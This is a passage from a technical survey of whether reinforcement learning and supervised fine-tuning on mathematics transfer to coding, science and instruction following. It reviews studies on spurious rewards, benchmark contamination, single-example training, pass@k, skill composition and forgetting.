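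Unlike Qwen models, the two OLMo2 models that Shao and colleagues trained improved substantially only when the reward tracked correct answers. The Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rewards. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Correct rewards do more than random ones. When the model trained on correct answers, its use of code rose at first and then declined as its accuracy in ordinary language improved. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python, the reward for boxed expressions stopped helping, but the reward for correct answers still produced gains. The reward for correct answers also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a contest written after the model's training data was collected. The other rewards changed the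 score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, whereas on AIME 2024, wrong labels and random rewards had each added 10.2 points.

### Memorized test problems

The contrast between the two contests suggests contamination. Wu and colleagues tested for it by showing models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Qwen also completed the text of six of the thirty AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025.

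Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, combining whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes in five or ten steps. An exact match with a long decimal is very rare, so they replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that grows as the answer gets closer. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score passed the best it had achieved in 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

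From this, Wu and colleagues infer that spurious rewards succeed because of contamination rather than mathematical strength. The evidence for contamination is very strong, but the arithmetic test is a weaker basis for ruling out other causes, because long sums differ from contest problems in more than novelty. For example, a habit of writing solutions as code might help with a counting problem but do little for a ten-step decimal calculation. Shao and colleagues also found that the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of stored answers cannot explain. Contamination and the habit of writing code probably both contributed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors the memorization explanation and traces the recall to particular layers of the network.

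Contaminated mathematics tests do not directly inflate a gain in coding, and LiveCodeBench lets testers choose recent problems. Results for transfer *into* mathematics are the most exposed to contamination. For example, Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B gained 12 points on MATH-500 after training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, but in Wu and colleagues' test, the same base model could complete 21.2% of the truncated MATH-500 problems word for word. The puzzles may have improved its reasoning or its retrieval of what it had stored, and a test on new problems would show which.

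### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the reward accurate but reduced the training set to one problem. They filled every batch with 128 copies of it and sampled eight attempts at each copy. Training on one geometry problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, and from 17.6% to 35.7% on average over six mathematical tests. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it gave nearly the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

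Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of it before training. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, while the answer key listed 12.8. A model cannot learn number theory or geometry from this problem, but the trained model's scores in those subjects rose as well.

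To measure how much of the gain came from formatting, Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem and rewarded any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. The average over the six tests rose from 17.6% to 29.2%, compared with 35.0% when the reward required the listed answer. Formatting, or something that comes with it, accounts for two thirds of the improvement. Rewarding the answer itself seems to have had some further effect, since it added the remaining 5.8 points.

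Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from showing the untrained model a few worked examples, which requires no training. By that standard, training on a single problem adds little to the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The untrained model averaged 22.4% on its own and 37.4% with the sail problem as a worked example in its prompt. Reinforcement learning on that problem raised the average to 40.2%. The comparison depends heavily on the example, though, since the untrained model averaged 21.7% with Qwen's four standard examples.

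The number of problems mattered more for the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Training on the sail problem alone raised its average by 6.9 points, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it by 11.7. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points from the sail problem and 2.3 from the full set. The finding that one problem works as well as a thousand therefore applies largely to Qwen models that have plenty of unused skill and poor answering habits.

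Formatting doesn't explain why the model kept improving on the tests long after it had learned its single training problem. Its accuracy on that problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but when it was trained on the geometry problem, its average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. GRPO gives no update when all eight attempts are right, so little of this gain can come from the reward alone. Wang and colleagues had also added a small bonus for varied outputs, and without it the model trained on the sail problem barely improved after step 150. They suggest that the model keeps exploring different ways of writing solutions, while the one known answer stops it from drifting into nonsense. Its solutions to the training problem did eventually become multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, but its answers to test problems stayed readable.

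Wang and colleagues also tested the models outside mathematics, on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

| Training set | Problems | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.0 | 30.2 |
| Sail problem | 1 | 52.0 | 32.2 |
| Geometry problem | 1 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| DeepScaleR subset | 1,209 | 42.2 | 29.9 |
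| MATH | 7,500 | 51.6 | 32.8 |

Training on a single geometry problem gave the largest gain in science, and training on the 1,209 problems made the model worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gains outside mathematics come from mathematical knowledge. But the Challenge scores are not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, and the two single-problem runs differ from each other by almost as much as either differs from the run on MATH. These figures are better evidence that some transfer needs very little mathematics than that training on one problem works best.

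*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to physics, chemistry and biology. Performance in all three improved after training on one carefully selected mathematical problem, and improved more after training on an artificial problem written to mix several subjects. The paper attributes the gains to the reasoning structure and skills in the sample. The gains could equally reflect how much the base model already knew, since no single problem contains much biology.

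### Giving the base model more attempts

Another way to look for existing skill is the pass@k comparison that Cheng and colleagues used, which gives the base model more attempts. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If training raises its pass@1 to 50%, the model becomes ten times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its pass@64 rises by less than four percentage points. A reader who saw only pass@1, the usual benchmark score, might infer that the model had gained a large new ability, whereas pass@64 would suggest that it had become more reliable at something it could already do.

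In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many base models with their trained versions. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
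| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but the trained model no longer solved about 43 problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. This can happen when training concentrates probability on a few successful approaches. If a model solves a problem through an unusual approach in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it that way at least once in 256 attempts. If training makes that approach a hundred times rarer, the chance drops to 2.5%.

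The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. With repeated sampling on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and a version trained on mathematics solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a separate comparison on part of LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 problems and a version trained on code solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models find good answers more efficiently without giving them new reasoning abilities. They found that distillation, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve, because the smaller model receives solutions it would not have written itself.

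Lucky guesses make the mathematical results harder to interpret. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that picks among them at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which requires a correct chain of thought as well as a correct answer, and concludes from results on this measure that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. The measure would lower a base model's score more than a trained model's if more of the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses.

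This objection weakens the AIME evidence more than the wider conclusion. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one valid chain of thought on five of six problems for the base model, excluding a seventh as ambiguous, and on four of six for the trained model. These samples are tiny, but the curves also cross in programming, where passing every hidden test by luck is nearly impossible.

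The result may also depend on the choice of tasks. Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k makes training look like mere reranking only on tasks where the base model already does fairly well. Cheng and colleagues' results on Zebra puzzles fit this view, but their 32B model's results on AIME do not. Yue and colleagues also leave open what longer or better training than their 450 steps could do. However, coverage shrank as their run went on, so more steps of the same recipe seem unlikely to reverse the result.

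A gain in reliability can also matter more than it sounds. Pass@256 is useful only to someone who can recognize a correct attempt among the 256. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would usually succeed on any one step within a few retries, but it finishes a task of ten dependent steps only about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time.

### Combining skills the model already has

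The most direct evidence for new skill comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knew beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings of text. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its first letter, then f turns "cat" into "tac" and g turns "tac" into "ttac". The study tested whether a model that can apply each function separately can learn to predict the result of applying one after the other.

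Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training problems combined functions, the model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to a different task on which the model had practised only the separate steps, but only because it already knew those steps. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the mechanism that transfer from mathematics would need.

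*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses the sampling objection in a setting where every pretraining example is known. A small model first learned to rewrite strings of symbols by simple rules, and was then trained with a reward for the correct final string. It then solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains levelled off. A sceptic could still call the result of the reward training amplification, since the pretrained model did occasionally solve such problems. But the distinction between amplifying an ability and creating one has little practical importance if the ability was out of reach for any realistic number of attempts before training and is dependable afterwards.

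*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result with chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five steps worked well when earlier supervised training had included some two-step chains. Without them it produced no improvement, although the model could do each step by itself. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. Starting difficulty is a plausible reason for the difference. A model that has never chained two steps may fail every attempt at a chain of three to five, and a group of failures gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues found that even simple combinations were enough to get learning started.

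These results suggest that the choice of mathematical problems matters a great deal. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that trained on separate mathematical skills and often scored above 69% on each, but still usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. It recommends training on multi-step problems for agents that call tools, because the harder part of tool use is choosing each call based on the previous result.

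It is still uncertain how far such learning transfers. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, found that models trained on the number game Countdown generalize to games with more numbers than they trained on. However, Li and colleagues had found that a Qwen model's HumanEval score collapsed after training on Countdown. A model can evidently get better at combining arithmetic steps without getting better at programming. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that reinforcement learning helps on unfamiliar tasks when they recombine familiar steps, which would explain both results if Countdown and programming share few steps.

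### Consequences for transfer

Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary mathematical training of Qwen models improves their results mainly by drawing on skills they already have. Training with random rewards, training on a single problem or even adding a sentence to the prompt achieves much of the same gain, and allowing a large number of attempts recovers most of the rest. The experiments on combining functions show that the same kind of training can also build abilities that the model did not usefully have, but they do not show how often training on contest mathematics does so.

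If mathematical training mainly brings out existing skill, its effect on coding or science depends on the base model. A model with much untapped programming ability would improve quickly, while one from another family might gain nothing from training on the same problems. Further training would bring diminishing returns. The coding problems that a mathematics-trained model solves should also be mostly ones its base model could solve in a few hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues made this comparison in the same subject the models were trained on. Repeating it on LiveCodeBench with the two checkpoints from Mistral's mathematics-only experiment would show whether the pattern holds across subjects. A third checkpoint, trained on the same mathematical problems with random rewards, would show how much of the 15.6-point coding gain depended on rewarding correct answers.

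If the model learns new ways to combine steps, transfer could keep growing as the problems get longer and more varied, and would reach any domain whose basic steps the model already knows. A developer who wants a system that is strong only in mathematics would then have to test it on other tasks throughout training, because a test of the base model would miss abilities that did not exist yet. If training only brings out abilities the base model already has, sampling that model heavily on other tasks before training would reveal most of what the training could bring out.

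## Comparisons of supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Imitation can also bring out abilities that a base model seldom uses, and it can add new ones when the solutions come from a stronger model. Many researchers still expect it to transfer worse than reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) gave this view its slogan and some of its most influential evidence.

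### New rules for familiar tasks

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

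Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. The card-game scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Test with the changed rule | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
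| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The pattern was the same when the scene changed instead of the rule. Reinforcement learning on cards with black suits raised success with red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, and reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%. SFT lowered success from the same starting rates to 13.7% with red suits and 11.1% in other cities.

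The navigation score of 1.3% probably overstates how much the model lost. A model that keeps answering "northeast" when the options are left and right gets almost every step wrong, even if it can still work out the route. The drop is strong evidence that SFT made the model reuse the answers it was trained on, but much weaker evidence that SFT destroyed any spatial skill.

The gains from reinforcement learning on the card game were small and depended on retries. A program checked each answer and returned the result to the model, which could then try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed one check during training, performance under the new rule improved by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points when they allowed ten.

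Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT on the card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. Too much SFT was also harmful, since reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from an overtrained SFT checkpoint.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang et al., 2025) attributes much of SFT's poor generalization to unvarying training prompts. If every prompt states the same rule, the rule's text does not help predict the solution, so training does not teach the model to use it. With varied prompts, SFT generalized well to unseen instructions without losing performance on the original task. Adding a chain of thought to the training solutions improved performance on harder versions of the tasks. SFT with both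 changes matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks.

Unvarying prompts cannot fully explain why SFT fails, however. Chu and colleagues also trained their reinforcement learning models under a single rule, and those models still improved under the other rule. Reinforcement learning seems able to generalize from a narrow training set that makes SFT fail.

All of these tests change only the details of the task, so a model could pass them even if training on mathematics did not improve its programming.

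### The Transferability Index and the public models

Huan and colleagues compared the two methods across subjects, first in a survey of public models and then in their own experiment. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning. The other reasoning tests were LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond, ACPBench's planning questions and HeadQA (questions from exams for healthcare specialists). The non-reasoning tests were IFEval, CoQA (conversations about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time) and HaluEval (spotting invented content).

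For each group of tests, they average the relative gains:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The Transferability Index of a group outside mathematics is then

TI = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics).

In an invented example, a model improves from 40% to 60% on one mathematical test and from 20% to 30% on another. Both are relative gains of 0.5, so ΔR for mathematics is 0.5. On other reasoning tests, the model improves from 50% to 60% in coding and from 10% to 15% in planning. These relative gains of 0.2 and 0.5 average 0.35, so the index is 70. On non-reasoning tests, it falls from 80% to 72% in following instructions and stays at 60% in reading, for an average of −0.05 and an index of −10.

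The same invented scores show how easily the index changes. If the planning score had risen by the same five points from 40% instead of 10%, the index for other reasoning would have been 32.5. With the original planning scores, the index would have been 700 if the mathematical scores had risen by only a twentieth of their starting values.

In the survey, Huan and colleagues report the index for nine models trained by SFT and six trained by reinforcement learning. On non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3.1 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to −166.3 for S1.1-7B, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. The two groups differed less on other reasoning tests, where all six reinforcement learning models and eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index.

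However, seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all six reinforcement learning models started from base models. An instruction-tuned model already follows instructions well, so its scores have a lot of room to fall, whereas a base model can gain simply by learning to answer properly. This difference alone could produce much of the contrast on non-reasoning tests. Model size also mattered, as the 32B version of S1.1 had an index of −36.8 on these tests, far less negative than the 7B version's.

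One pair of models in the survey avoids the problem of unequal starting points. Huan and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-14B-Base on the data behind General-Reasoner, which its developers had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning. The SFT version had indices of 147.7 for other reasoning and −56.6 for non-reasoning, compared with 262.9 and 38.9 for General-Reasoner. The 232,000 training examples included chemistry and business, so the comparison supports the claim about training methods but does not isolate transfer from mathematics.

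### The same mathematical problems, trained two ways

In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base using about 47,000 mathematical problems. They trained one with GRPO and two with SFT. One SFT copy was trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its long reasoning mode on, and the other on solutions it wrote with that mode off.

| Test | Base (%) | SFT, long reasoning (%) | SFT, short solutions (%) | GRPO (%) |
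|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
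| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

On three of the four mathematical tests, SFT on long reasoning came within four points of GRPO, so a failure to learn mathematics cannot explain its losses elsewhere. On the fourth, OlympiadBench, both SFT copies fell below the base model. SFT on long reasoning also did nearly as well as GRPO on GPQA. The larger losses were in coding and especially on the four non-reasoning tests, where both SFT copies fell below the base model every time.

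The index is a poor guide to these results. For other reasoning, the published values are 68.6 for SFT on long reasoning and 79.6 for GRPO, but applying the formula to the scores in the table gives about 86 and 84, which puts SFT slightly ahead. Without ACPBench, which has a very low starting score, the index is about 15 for GRPO and about zero for SFT. The copy trained on short solutions has the highest published index, 741.5, because it learned so little mathematics that the formula divides by a very small number. The raw scores are more informative. GRPO scored higher than both SFT copies on three of the four other reasoning tests and all four non-reasoning tests.

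Some of the non-reasoning losses are suspicious. HaluEval questions require a yes or no answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is almost certainly giving answers that the grader can't parse. That is a real fault, because a model that doesn't answer yes or no when asked is less useful, but it doesn't mean the model has lost the ability to recognize invented content.

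Besides the source of the text and the treatment of failed attempts, the runs differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The rate for SFT was 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the rate for GRPO. The number of updates was nearly the same, at 140 for GRPO and about 138 for SFT, calculated from the dataset and batch sizes, but the same number may not be equally adequate for both methods. Huan and colleagues had switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so the penalty cannot have protected the model's other abilities.

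### Scores that fall and then recover

Training length matters a great deal. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same base model, the same source of solutions (Qwen3-32B) and the same learning rate for SFT. They trained on 20,480 solutions to mathematical problems, all with long reasoning, for eight passes of 80 updates each, and tested the model along the way. The scores below are averages of three runs.

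| Updates | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) | Average IFEval response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 14,000 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 6,900 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

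After 20 updates the model looks badly damaged, but after 640 it beats the base model on every test in the table. The response lengths suggest that the model first learns that solutions are long and only later learns how to end one. At 20 updates its average response to an IFEval prompt was 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, and a response that never reaches an answer scores zero, whatever the model knows. The scores recovered as the responses got shorter. Imitation did not keep this mathematics model weak in other subjects, because more training on the same mathematics undid the weakness.

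The pattern explains only part of what Huan and colleagues found. Their SFT run was about as long as 140 of Ren and colleagues' updates. By that point, Ren and colleagues' model scored well above its starting level on LiveCodeBench, whereas Huan and colleagues' model scored 7.8 points below its own. The results differ even more on HaluEval, where Ren and colleagues' model rose from 54.7% to 72.0% after a single pass through the training data. The two teams evidently measured somewhat different things, as even the base model, before any fine-tuning, scored 29.7% on LiveCodeBench in one study and 37.5% in the other. Ren and colleagues also removed the model's reasoning before checking IFEval responses. A grader that included the reasoning would fail many responses that did follow the instructions, for example when the user had set a word limit.

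Repeating training data improved SFT's transfer to other subjects, which counts against the idea that SFT memorizes. With the number of updates fixed at 640 and the batch size at 32, Ren and colleagues compared one pass through all 20,480 solutions with eight passes through an eighth of them. The smaller, repeated set did better on LiveCodeBench (51.7% against 45.4%) and on GPQA (59.9% against 46.8%). If the model had merely been storing its training solutions, repeating fewer problems should have hurt its performance on other subjects. Overtraining took an aggressive schedule. Scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, never reduced it and trained for 16 passes.

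Other models recovered less completely. Granite-4.1-8B rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench over the full training but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval. InternLM2.5-20B also ended about four points down on IFEval. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was still producing overlong responses at the end of training, averaging 28,900 tokens on LiveCodeBench, and its score had slipped from 9.1% to 7.0%. SFT can therefore cause lasting forgetting, depending on the model and the ability. Even the successful 14B model became less safe, as the share of harmful requests it fully answered rose from 20.0% to 53.7%.

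### Whose solutions the model copies

Ren and colleagues also kept the problems, base model, objective and schedule fixed and changed only the solutions. Training on human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection in which many solutions skip steps, lowered the 14B model's LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%. It even lowered the model's MATH-500 score, from 77.8% to 74.8%. Training on Qwen3-32B's solutions with long reasoning raised the LiveCodeBench score to 55.1%. The two LiveCodeBench scores after training differ by 34.7 points, more than the gap between SFT and GRPO in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

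A model fine-tuned on Qwen3-32B's final solutions, without the exploratory reasoning, scored 40.3% on LiveCodeBench. It followed instructions better than a model trained on the full reasoning, scoring 71.7% on IFEval compared with 68.9%. Which solutions transfer best therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about reasoning or instruction following.

The most surprising gains came from SFT on 20,000 long solutions to puzzles from the number game Countdown, which raised the 14B model's score from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning on Countdown made a smaller Qwen model much worse at writing Python. The starting models differ too much for a direct comparison, but SFT has one clear advantage here. The model can learn from Qwen3-32B's solutions how to check a result and abandon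 a bad approach, while a model rewarded only for right answers has to discover these habits itself.

A student model that learns from a teacher's mathematical reasoning also copies the teacher's general way of working, which the teacher acquired from training on many subjects. Improvement in coding after SFT on mathematics may therefore come as much from the teacher as from the mathematics. GRPO with answer checking has no teacher to copy, so the only such influence is whatever the starting model had already absorbed.

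The choice of strong teacher can also affect SFT results, even when the solutions are correct. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-0528 with SFT on reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Training on the DeepSeek text reached a much lower loss but gave worse results on reasoning benchmarks. Removing solutions that frequently branched into new approaches improved the average over five benchmarks by 3.6%. Ren and colleagues, however, saw little change when they replaced Qwen3-32B's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle images. It also attributes the generalization gap between RL and SFT to the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it.

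SFT can lower scores across many subjects even when the dataset is small and good. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports results for instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters after SFT on LIMO, a compact set of mathematical solutions. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell in nearly every subject. Llama's scores fell by 11.97% in engineering, 0.26% in history and 0.89% even in mathematics. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that transfer would be weak in models this small and already instruction-tuned, but the large drop in engineering is still notable because engineering is much closer to mathematics than history is. A subject's similarity to mathematics apparently affects how much SFT disturbs it as well as how much it can gain.

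### Smaller steps

The fiftyfold difference in learning rate is an obvious possible explanation for the severe forgetting Huan and colleagues found after SFT. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of learning rate by fine-tuning models to do medical calculations from patient notes and to classify shopping products. They measured general ability by averaging scores on IFEval, GSM8K's school math problems and HumanEval's short programming tasks. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models did about as well on the new task as at much higher rates and lost far less general ability. Lin, Wang and colleagues point out that studies reporting severe forgetting, including Huan and colleagues', had mostly used higher rates.

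The paper also derives a bound on forgetting. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, the loss on old tasks is at most k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ, where λ is the effective step size and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so some forgetting may remain however small the steps are. The bound covers the worst case and does not predict how much a given model will forget, but it fits the paper's finding that low learning rates reduced forgetting without always eliminating it.

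*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisits setups where earlier papers reported severe forgetting. In one, which trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose tool calls, two SFT settings did almost equally well on the new task. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower, about one question in a test of 97, but retained 9.27 points more on a broad suite of older abilities. A developer who chose the setting with the best tool-use score would have picked the one that forgot more, and might then have blamed the forgetting on SFT rather than on the choice of setting.

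In another setup, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions. A retuned SFT run matched GRPO on MMLU with essentially no loss of other abilities. This is the most direct evidence that SFT can preserve other abilities as well as reinforcement learning does. However, none of their tasks was mathematical, and they chose their outside tests to detect forgetting, so the result does not show whether either method produces positive transfer.

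When fine-tuning on mathematical solutions with long reasoning, a lower learning rate can hurt performance outside mathematics. When Ren and colleagues reduced the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and trained for one pass, the LiveCodeBench score dropped from 42.2% to 34.4% and the IFEval score from 54.3% to 40.5%. A second pass at the lower rate raised the IFEval score by only about one point.

The two findings are compatible if learning to reason at length involves a temporary drop in performance. A low learning rate would then prolong the drop. On a task that the model can learn without this drop, a low rate avoids needless damage. A rate much lower than 10⁻⁵ might avoid the drop altogether, but probably because the model would learn little of the reasoning. Learning rate and training length therefore have to be tuned together. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also finds that sensitivity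 to the learning rate varies with the model and the new task, and its experiments do not establish a rate that is safe for all of them.

Careful tuning of SFT is not yet the norm. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered its models' general capability by 33.2 points on average. In one example, SFT raised a model's mathematical correctness from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. A user who asks for a solution in a given format needs both abilities, so an average over separate tests can make such a model look more useful than it is.

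### Giving unlikely words less weight

SFT can also disturb a model because it gives the most weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The loss for a token with probability p is −log p, and its gradient is −1/p times the gradient of p. The size of this factor is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 100 for one with probability 0.01. Some low-probability tokens carry the mathematical idea that the model was missing, while others are quirks of the author's style.

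*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduces DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability the model assigns to that token, treated as a constant. This cancels the factor of 1/p in the gradient, so unlikely tokens no longer get disproportionately large updates. In reinforcement learning terms, DFT removes the implicit reward in ordinary SFT that is largest for the text the model was least likely to write.

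Lin, Wang and colleagues proposed TALR, a related method that can reduce the weight of unlikely tokens less sharply than DFT does. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weight as exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the token's loss, −log p, so the weight equals p raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1 the weight is the same as in DFT, and with τ = 2 a token of probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01. A minimum weight ensures that very unlikely tokens still contribute to training. As the model learns, hard tokens become more likely and their weights rise.

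*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) provides an independent test by training Qwen3-4B to write Galician and comparing its responses with those of the original model.

| Method | Win rate in Galician, ties adjusted (%) | Change on IFEval (points) | Average change on four general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 89.0 | −25.1 | −14.3 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 77.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
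| TALR | 77.5 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| DFT | 80.0 | +5.2 | +2.4 |

A small learning rate removed nearly all of the forgetting by itself, and DFT removed slightly more. All three alternatives learned less Galician than ordinary SFT, so they forgot less partly because they changed the model less. Lin, Wang and colleagues' own medical results show a similar tradeoff. At the low learning rate, TALR raised average general ability from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered accuracy on the medical task from 53.4% to 50.1%.

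DFT's advantage in mathematics may be smaller when the training solutions are good. One of the datasets used for DFT was NuminaMath, and ordinary SFT on its human-written solutions made Ren and colleagues' model worse. Because DFT gives unlikely tokens less weight, it will look especially good on text that the model is better off not copying closely.

Reweighting also lacks GRPO's on-policy data and its negative weights for failed attempts. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that reweighting can suppress or amplify the push towards a token but cannot reverse a harmful feature the model has already learned.

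### What is left for the objective

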